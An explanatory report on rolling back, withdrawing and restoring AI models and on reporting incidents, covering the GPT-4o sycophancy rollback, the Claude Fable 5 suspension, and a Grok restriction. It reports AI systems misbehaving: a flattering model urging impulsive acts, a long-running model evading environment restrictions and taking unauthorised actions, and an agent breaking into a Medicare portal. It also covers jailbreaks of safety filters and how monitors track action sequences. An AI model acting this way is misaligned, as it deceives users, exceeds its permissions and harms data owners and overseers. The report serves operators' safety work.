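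Hilton also recommends that a team that hasn't rolled back in a few weeks do so "just because", while the current release is healthy, and then roll forward again. If this rehearsal fails, the team can return to a working release and find out why. A full rehearsal with a large model would tie up a lot of hardware, so an operator could rehearse on 1% of traffic instead. This would test the stored files and the routing, but not whether there are enough servers.

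According to Google, small releases are easier to roll back because each one contains fewer changes. If an update combines five changes and one is harmful, a rollback removes the other four as well. This is a problem for language models, whose updates often combine many changes in a single new set of weights.

### How the GPT-4o update of April 2025 went wrong

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic, or excessively flattering and agreeable. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025).

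OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. It often tested many small training adjustments separately and then combined them into an update. OpenAI first trained the model on examples of ideal responses. It then used reinforcement learning, scoring the model's own responses with several reward signals and training the model to make highly rated kinds of responses more likely.

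The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, among others. One was an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them.

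An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have 20%, the frank response scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. Suppose three changes each move five percentage points of weight from the main signal to users' ratings. With any one of them, the frank response still scores higher, 0.725 to 0.675, so a team that tested the changes one at a time would find nothing wrong. With all three, the main signal has 65% of the weight and the flattering response scores higher, 0.705 to 0.695.

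The combined model generally looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations (fixed sets of questions), including those on behaviour. The company's safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In a small A/B test, users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's experts also talk to each candidate model, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some reported that this one "felt" slightly off.

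Nobody had asked these testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. It therefore had to weigh favourable figures against a few people's unease. It chose to launch, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The good A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because the update had trained the model partly on users' approval and the test also relied heavily on users' approval. A model that had learned to please people would be expected to do well. In the review, only the testers noticed the problem. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post of the same name, thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions.

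### Five days from release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* entry for that Friday mentions "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended.

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. On Tuesday, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the rollback was complete for free users, while the company was still working on it for paying subscribers, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI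 to Roll Back Update* (2025). All users had the previous version by late Tuesday.

After the release began, OpenAI took about three days to be sure of the fault and two more to remove it. An instant rollback on Monday would have removed it one day sooner. If the company had acted on the testers' doubts, or had first released the update to a small share of users for a week, most people would never have used the faulty version.

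OpenAI's rollback may also have left part of the problem in place. Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", in a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), but the company reverted only the latest one. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but if an earlier update had also made the model more flattering, going back one version would have removed only some of the effect. When a fault has built up over several updates, engineers need to test older versions as well as the previous one.

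After the rollback, OpenAI promised several changes to its launch reviews:

- It would treat behaviour problems such as hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
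- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter notice published that Tuesday, OpenAI also said it planned to change how it used feedback, giving much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This addresses the cause more directly than the other promises, which are about catching a bad model after training.

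### Why a filter would have served poorly

Flattery is a matter of degree. Praise for a good essay is fine, and so is one overly generous remark about a weak one. The April update was harmful because the model was too agreeable across millions of conversations, but a filter checks one exchange at a time.

Suppose a classifier scores every response for flattery. The earlier version's scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the new version's average 55 with the same spread. (These numbers are also invented.) A filter that stops everything above 70 would stop about 6.7% of the new version's responses and let through the rest, most of them more flattering than they should be. The same filter would have stopped about 2.3% of the earlier version's responses, so roughly a third of the stops would have nothing to do with the update.

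The same classifier would be useful for comparing the versions. With 100 responses from each version, the 5-point difference between the averages is about 3.5 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. An operator could therefore use a flattery classifier to decide whether to release or roll back a model, even though it would make a poor filter.

Filters can also help trigger a rollback. On June 6, 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. The update was supposed to improve the length of the model's responses, but OpenAI's automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags.

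### Later cases

Two settings changes in 2026 are mixed evidence on whether operators have become faster at undoing harmful changes. On January 10, OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT after observing that users preferred faster responses. It also mistakenly shortened a third, Extended, which is for questions that need more careful reasoning. It restored Extended on February 4, after 25 days, which was five times as long as the GPT-4o fault lasted. In April, Anthropic removed harmful word limits from Claude Code's prompt after four days.

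Shorter thinking is harder to notice than gushing praise, but this fault should have been easy to detect automatically. A program could compare each live setting with the value engineers had approved, without anyone grading an answer. OpenAI also didn't list the January change in its release notes until it announced the repair, although it had promised in 2025 to announce subtle updates proactively.

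The promise to block launches over behaviour has held up better in at least one serious case. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was too prone to misleading users and going beyond its instructions, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026). Deception was on the 2025 list of blocking concerns. But the decision followed weeks of reports about OpenAI's models breaking into websites during tests, so it's hard to tell how much the new launch rules contributed. The decision also doesn't show that OpenAI would hold back a popular model over its tone.

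Flattery came up again on October 29, 2026, when OpenAI updated the GPT-6 model that free users get in ChatGPT to make it more concise and less flattering, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. This roll forward seems reasonable for a mild fault with no emergency, since going back to an older model would have taken away every other improvement in GPT-6.

### What to restore along with the weights

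Some parts of a system work properly only with one version of the model. The clearest example is a linear probe, which reads one model's activations. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) point out that a new model may need newly labelled data and a newly trained probe, and that updating a model can make an existing probe less accurate.

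It is uncertain how much accuracy a probe loses when the model changes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models derived from the same base, one trained for chat and one trained on a stronger model's reasoning. The direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes ranked prompts almost as well as before. Their AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, changed by −0.015 to +0.053 across two test sets.

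This is good evidence that not every update breaks a probe. A probe's score depends only on activity along one direction, so large changes elsewhere in the activations may not affect it. But AUC measures ranking, and a filter also needs the right threshold. For example, if harmless scores follow a bell curve and the operator has set the threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate, a rise of half a standard deviation in every score leaves the AUC unchanged but raises the false-positive rate to about 0.48%. If the scores fall instead, the probe misses more harmful exchanges.

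The position where a probe reads the model may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with versions that had further training. Probes for a text's authorship transferred well at positions within the text, but less well at the point where the model forms its answer.

Bakker and Louizos designed a probe that is easier to move between models. Every model processes the same set of example texts, called anchors, and the probe uses the angles between a new exchange's activations and those of the anchors. A model of any size can produce these angles. On one set of safety data, the average AUC was 0.949 when the researchers trained and tested the probe on the same model, and 0.864 when they moved it to another. On a second set, it fell from 0.875 to 0.836. These models were developed independently, so they probably differ far more than two updates of the same model. The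 design also held up better than ordinary probes after updates.

None of these studies tested a rollback on a live service, so the advice to restore the matching probe is an inference. Keeping that probe takes little storage because it is tiny compared with the model. If the matching probe is missing, engineers can run the newer probe on stored harmful and harmless exchanges using the restored model, then reset its threshold before relying on it.

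A model version may also include prompts and settings. OpenAI tunes thinking time separately for each model and warns that the levels aren't directly comparable between models. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, it offers business and education customers temporary access to some older models if their workflows rely on one. The table lists the likely problems if an operator restores only the weights.

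| Part left over from the newer version | What may go wrong after the rollback | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | It misses harmful exchanges or stops more harmless ones | Bakker and Louizos on updates; Tsatsos found little loss in ranking |
| Threshold of a text classifier | The flag rate changes because the earlier model writes differently | Inference |
| System prompt | A line that restrained the newer model makes the earlier one too curt or cautious | Inference |
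| Thinking-time settings | The same setting gives too much or too little reasoning | Inference from OpenAI's separate tuning |
| Customers' prompts and tests | Products that customers adjusted for the newer model stop working well | Inference from OpenAI's temporary access |
| Saved memories and conversations | The earlier model continues from text that the faulty one wrote | Inference |

The problem in the last row resembles one that Hilton describes with databases. If a new release changes the format of a database, the earlier release may be unable to read it. He recommends an intermediate release that can handle the new format but has no new features. Engineers install this first, then change the database, and then release the new features. If those features fail, the engineers can go back to the intermediate release without changing the database.

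The April update to GPT-4o changed when the model saved memories about its users. An older model can read memories because they are text, but it may also continue the flattering tone of a long conversation. An operator could test for this by giving the restored model conversations that began under the faulty one.

### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback changes only later responses. In the GPT-4o case, Fortune (2025) quoted Willison's warning that people might make important life decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good. OpenAI acknowledged that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year before. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so if one in 100,000 acted on bad advice during those five days, that would be 5,000 people whom the rollback did not help. An operator with suitable logs could at least put a notice in the affected conversations.

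Rolling back a model doesn't undo actions it has already taken. If a faulty agent has deleted files or emailed a customer, restoring an earlier model won't recover the files or unsend the email. The operator can limit this damage only in advance. In September 2025, OpenAI updated the Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave, to have agents prefer reversible actions and minimize irreversible ones. A record of each action and the model version behind it would also help engineers find and repair what they can.

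A developer can't roll back weights that people have already downloaded. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 for people to run and customise on their own infrastructure. If OpenAI found a fault, it could publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but each user would decide whether to do so.

### The return of GPT-4o in August 2025

Users can also come to depend on a version, which makes it harder to remove. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users objected so strongly that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, after only 24 hours according to *OpenAI GPT-4o ilə vidalaşır* (2026) from the Azerbaijani technology site InfoCity. OpenAI kept GPT-5 in place and offered GPT-4o as an option, rather than moving everyone back to it.

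OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they liked GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Some users had become emotionally attached to it and saw it as a source of support. The trait that made people dependent on GPT-4o was therefore close to the fault that had prompted OpenAI's April rollback. When an operator corrects such a fault, it can distress the people the fault affected most.

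OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after two weeks' notice. By then it had added more ways to adjust the tone of newer models, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many wanted the model, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. Business and education customers kept it until April 3 in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT they had set up for particular tasks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

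The staged retirement gave people time to adapt, unlike the removal in August, but complaints about retirements continued. When OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it would remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on December 23, one user called it the only model usable for cybersecurity research and others praised its writing, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026).

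OpenAI's policy is generally to retire models two generations back, which frees computing power for newer ones. The company can store the old weights at little cost, but once it has given the old model's servers to another model, it needs to find that capacity again before it can roll back.

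## Withdrawing a model and restoring it with new safeguards

An operator withdraws a model when rolling back to an earlier version would not remove the danger, or when a government forces it to. Closing access takes hours at most, but reopening it takes longer because the operator has to fix the fault and convince other people that the fix works. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off Claude Fable 5 within five hours of receiving a government order and took more than two weeks to restore it.

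### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. However, CNAS, citing the model's system card, reports that the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days.

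Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past the safeguards. Amazon called administration officials about it on Thursday night, and at least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Accounts of Friday, June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the government spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

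The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. An online service usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but not their nationality. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. American users lost access even though the directive didn't cover them. Security teams using Mythos 5 also lost access, although the reported fault was in Fable 5's safeguards.

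The legal basis was doubtful. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes an expert who said the Commerce Department had never used this power before. Other specialists pointed out that export rules don't control remote access, which is how customers use AI models. But the department had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", so Anthropic complied before arguing its case.

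### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the suspension. On June 26, Commerce allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, the permission covered those organisations' foreign employees too. Anthropic therefore only had to recognise a customer on the list, which avoided the nationality problem. The less protected model came back first because the government knew who would be using it.

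For Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that blocks the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own products on July 1, but customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds had to wait for each platform to re-enable it.

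Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining cases may produce too little information to help an attacker. It did not publish the number of attempts, so outsiders can't tell how precise the figure is. A per-attempt block rate also understates a persistent attacker's chance of success. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, however, and Anthropic's offline monitoring could detect a long run of flagged attempts.

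Programmers had more routine coding requests wrongly flagged, though Anthropic did not say how often this happened. When it later proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, Anthropic also described what Fable 5's filters should block, and it listed debugging and fixing simple flaws as benign. By that standard, most of the extra blocks are mistakes.

Even a small increase in false flags matters because a coding agent makes many requests in one session. As a hypothetical example, suppose a session has 200 requests and the filter wrongly flags 0.05% of them at random. About 10% of sessions would have at least one false flag. If the new classifier raised the hypothetical rate to 0.2%, about 33% of sessions would. Fallback to Opus 4.8 let flagged sessions continue.

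### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic maintained from the start that the bypass was minor, describing the findings in its June 12 statement as a few simple software flaws that were already known. Anthropic later found in tests that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout the suspension, so if Anthropic's tests are right, attackers could have used it to obtain everything in Amazon's report.

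The company also objected to the standard behind the order. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that recalling models because of such jailbreaks would stop almost all new releases.

The government gave several reasons. In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none exceeded the bar that Mythos had set. This directly answered Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. Officials were worried about what Fable 5 might do without its safeguards, which they could not learn from weaker models.

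Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accuses the company of "recklessness", while a source close to Anthropic says the company received no details and never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company that believes a finding is trivial may sound dismissive to an official who believes it is dangerous, especially if neither has shown the other evidence.

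The most detailed outside assessment came from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and has advised the government on export controls. After reading the Amazon researchers' report, which Anthropic had given her, she told the Washington Examiner, in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), that the researchers had used known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. The report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real software. She thought officials had misread it, and that blocking such work would make models worse at helping defenders.

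More than 80 security executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, but some technical reviewers in government apparently disagreed. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that reviewers at the National Security Agency, along with Amazon's executives, had raised concerns about possible jailbreaks.

Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives the best argument for intervening. Anthropic had itself decided the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people could easily get past those safeguards, the public version would carry much of the same risk.

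The dispute was therefore about both how much the outputs in Amazon's report would help an attacker and whether the same technique could have reached abilities that only Mythos had. The public evidence suggests that the outputs would help very little. Tests on known and planted flaws can't settle the second question, because they show that a request got past the filter but not how much the model could have done afterwards. A better test would apply the technique to flaws too difficult for weaker models to find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no Mythos-level abilities, but it has published only the comparison on Amazon's examples.

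| Claim | Who makes it | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models can reproduce the findings | Anthropic | Moussouris confirms that the flaws were known or planted; the tests of other models rest on Anthropic alone |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | Rests on Anthropic alone |
| No universal jailbreak of Fable 5 was known at its return | Anthropic | Rests on Anthropic alone |
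| CAISI's researchers agree that the old and new safeguards are "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic | Press reports confirm the testing, but the verdict rests on Anthropic's account |
| The bypass opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos | Officials, through Fox Business | No public evidence; Anthropic denies it |

CAISI could have settled some of this by publishing its results, but the Center for AI Safety reports that, days after a June 2 executive order on AI, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations. Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. His statement confirms the decision but doesn't include the measurements behind it.

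### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes how the company temporarily withdrew a model it had given to some of its staff. The model was designed to work by itself for very long periods. In several cases, it got around restrictions on its environment and took unauthorised actions. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour, so the company paused access while it built new safeguards.

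The harm came from a sequence of actions, so a filter on the model's text would not have been enough. Copying a file, renaming it and uploading it are all routine, but together they could send private data out of a company. A filter that checks each command separately may therefore approve the whole sequence. OpenAI needed a monitor that could recognise what a long series of ordinary-looking steps would lead to, whereas Anthropic could train a classifier to recognise a particular kind of cybersecurity request.

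An example with invented numbers shows how much earlier steps can add to a monitor's evidence. Suppose one session in 1,000 involves an attempt to get around a restriction, and a session contains 12 steps that are each twice as likely in such an attempt as in normal work. A monitor that uses only one step would estimate the probability of an attempt at about 0.2%. If the steps are independent evidence, a monitor that uses all 12 would multiply the odds by 2¹², or 4,096, and estimate the probability at about 80%.

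OpenAI's new monitor reviews the model's whole sequence of actions for signs that it is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. For a task that runs for days, a pause does much less damage than a refusal that discards the work. However, this safeguard depends on the user reading the alert carefully, which may not happen after repeated false alarms.

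Reviewing whole sequences can also require a lot of computing. In a session of 1,000 steps, a monitor that reread the entire record after every step would read 500,500 steps in total. Rereading it every 50 steps would reduce the total to 10,500, but the model could take up to 50 actions before the next check. Reusing earlier computation would reduce the amount of computing needed. For actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or publishing code, an operator should still check before the model acts.

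OpenAI changed the model as well as the monitoring. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and training them to remember made them behave better for longer. It also turned the observed failures into new tests and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited internal access, and several weeks later reported that it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards since the restoration. This claim comes only from OpenAI and covers only that deployment, not the test from which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face the same month.

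### Restricting one feature of Grok

An operator can also withdraw one feature and leave the rest of a model running. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them appear nearly undressed. On January 9, X limited Grok's image generation and editing on the network to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make such images, and those who did were easier to identify, but the feature still produced the images. People could also use it through Grok's separate app and website.

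Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok that weekend, and the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on January 12. On January 14, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account on the network from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26. Indonesia and Malaysia later restored access after X promised further safeguards.

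The restrictions only partly worked. Grok's public account on X stopped producing such images in large numbers, but Reuters reporters who uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues found that the chatbot would still sexualise them, even when told that the person had not consented. It did so for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) near the end of the month, a drop small enough to be chance. X had restricted the most visible route to the feature, but other routes to the same image model stayed open. To withdraw a feature, an operator needs a list of every app, website and developer interface that offers it, and has to test each one after the change.

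### Conditions for restoring access

The operator, or the government that ordered the withdrawal, should state at the start what condition must be met for the model to return. Sacks said on June 13 that the administration wanted to lift the restriction on Fable 5 once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, which left open how good the patch had to be. Five days later, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) for the specific criteria, the timeline and the name of whoever would decide.

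The final terms went beyond a patch. According to DW, Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity in his letter lifting the controls. These commitments may be sensible, but the June 12 directive did not give Anthropic's engineers enough information to work toward them.

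A useful condition for restoring the model is one that engineers can measure. After a jailbreak, for example, the condition might require the new filter to block 99% of 1,000 attempts, including variations on the original jailbreak, while adding no more than a set number of false flags on ordinary coding requests.

Engineers then have to test the fix against the original finding. This is easiest with a text jailbreak, because they can rerun the same prompts. An agent's behaviour is harder to reproduce exactly. OpenAI notes that its model did not always repeat the unwanted action, partly because of randomness and partly because the reconstructed environment was imperfect. A replay in which the model behaves well doesn't test whether the monitor catches the fault. If a fault recurs in 30% of replays, the operator needs about 33 replays to test the monitor on it ten times.

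Someone outside the company should repeat the test. A tester who tried a technique 300 times without success could be about 95% confident that the filter blocks it at least 99% of the time, provided the attempts were independent and representative. Making 300 attempts is little work compared with an 18-day suspension. The tester also needs to publish the result, or at least the number of attempts and successes, if the public is to rely on it.

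Outside testing can lapse after the crisis ends. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK institute did not get to test the successor model, Mythos 5.1, before its release. The institute can still find problems later, but by then users have the model. The institute quickly jailbroke Fable 5 before that model's launch, which suggests that early testing was useful.

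Operators should restore access in stages, starting with users they can identify. Mythos 5 returned this way, and OpenAI's long-running model went back to limited internal use. Fable 5 instead returned to users worldwide on July 1. If Anthropic had first restored it to 1% of them for a day or two, it could have measured how many more coding requests the new classifier blocked before the change affected everyone. By then, the government was also asking for staged access to other models. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at first. OpenAI agreed but said it didn't think such a process should become the long-term default.

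Restoring a model should be followed by closer monitoring, with a clear trigger for closing access again. Anthropic already kept Fable 5's traffic for 30 days. When the model returned, the company opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks, and promised to notify the government of significant ones and share its new safeguards for independent testing. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but "circumstances" is too vague for either side to know when that would happen.

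Operators also have to keep monitoring while they loosen the safeguards. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt users less, and Anthropic promised to reduce false flags on coding. Each adjustment could reopen the original gap, so engineers should retest the original finding after each one.

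## Reporting an incident and reviewing it afterwards

An operator may have to report an incident long before it finishes fixing the problem. The shortest legal deadlines are 24 to 72 hours, while Anthropic needed 18 days to bring back Claude Fable 5. The European Union and California already have reporting rules for the most advanced models, and New York's take effect on January 1, 2027.

### Who must be told, and when

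According to the European Commission, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the few companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models on the EU market. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on incidents. The state rules are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

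Both state laws require reports of a "critical safety incident", which they define as any of the following:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

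A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

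| | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies that signed the Code and provide a model with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| What they report | Serious harm to which the model contributed, directly or indirectly | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident |
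| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
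| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| Later reports | Updates at least every four weeks; a final report within 60 days of resolution | Optional amendments | Optional amendments |

The EU deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. Suppose it learns on March 1 that its model was involved in a serious cyberattack, and resolves the incident on April 20. Its first report is due by March 6. If it files that report on March 6, an update is due by April 3. The final report is due by June 19.

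The first EU report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's role, and the company's response. The root cause can wait for a later report, and if the company doesn't have some of the information yet, it only has to record that it is missing. The state reports are much shorter. They must include the date, a plain description of the event, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

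Companies may worry that reporting an incident will count against them. The Code's signatories recognise that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation, such as failing to report an incident, and up to $3 million for each later one.

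The public may never see these reports, because both states exempt them from public-records requests. However, New York's new office must publish anonymised totals every year from 2028.

### Three events that may or may not be reportable

If a filter stops working for two hours and requests go through unchecked, but nobody knows of any harm, none of the three sets of rules appears to require a report. The Code would call this a near miss, meaning a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A company has to report data on near misses only if they are connected to a serious incident. The operator should still search the two hours of traffic, because if somebody used the gap to carry out a serious cyberattack, the EU's five days would start when the operator found out.

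If a researcher finds a way past the filter and reports it privately, the bypass isn't a critical safety incident under the state laws unless serious harm follows. The deception category doesn't apply, because it covers a model that deceives its developer, not a person who deceives the model. Under the Code, a bypass that hurt nobody would probably also be a near miss. On the public evidence, the bypass that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 would probably not have been reportable under any of these rules. Anthropic's later promise to notify the government of significant jailbreaks goes further than these rules require.

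The third event is a rollback for bad behaviour. No rule requires a report of the rollback itself, so whether the operator must report depends on what the model did. If an overly agreeable model encouraged a user to stop taking medication and the user was hospitalised, the EU deadline would be 15 days, or 10 if the user died. The same death would not meet California's or New York's definition, because in a case like this both require a much larger disaster. But if the operator rolled the model back because it had deceived staff to escape monitoring, both states could require a report even though nobody was hurt.

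These answers leave room for judgement. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. For instance, the Code does not specify how many users must be affected or how much damage must be done before a cybersecurity breach becomes serious. An operator should decide beforehand how it will treat borderline cases, and record its reasons whenever it decides not to report.

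### The late warning to Australia

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal AI agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

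OpenAI learned of this only in August, while reviewing past training and evaluation runs after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had documented the breach by August 12. OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10 by emailing an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, receives security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness in its portal on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email.

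The breach therefore went unrecorded for up to 54 days, and OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell the agency. Throughout this time, anyone else who found the portal's weakness could have exploited it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and called the response "not good enough". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but that he now thought it better to inform people even with partial information. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

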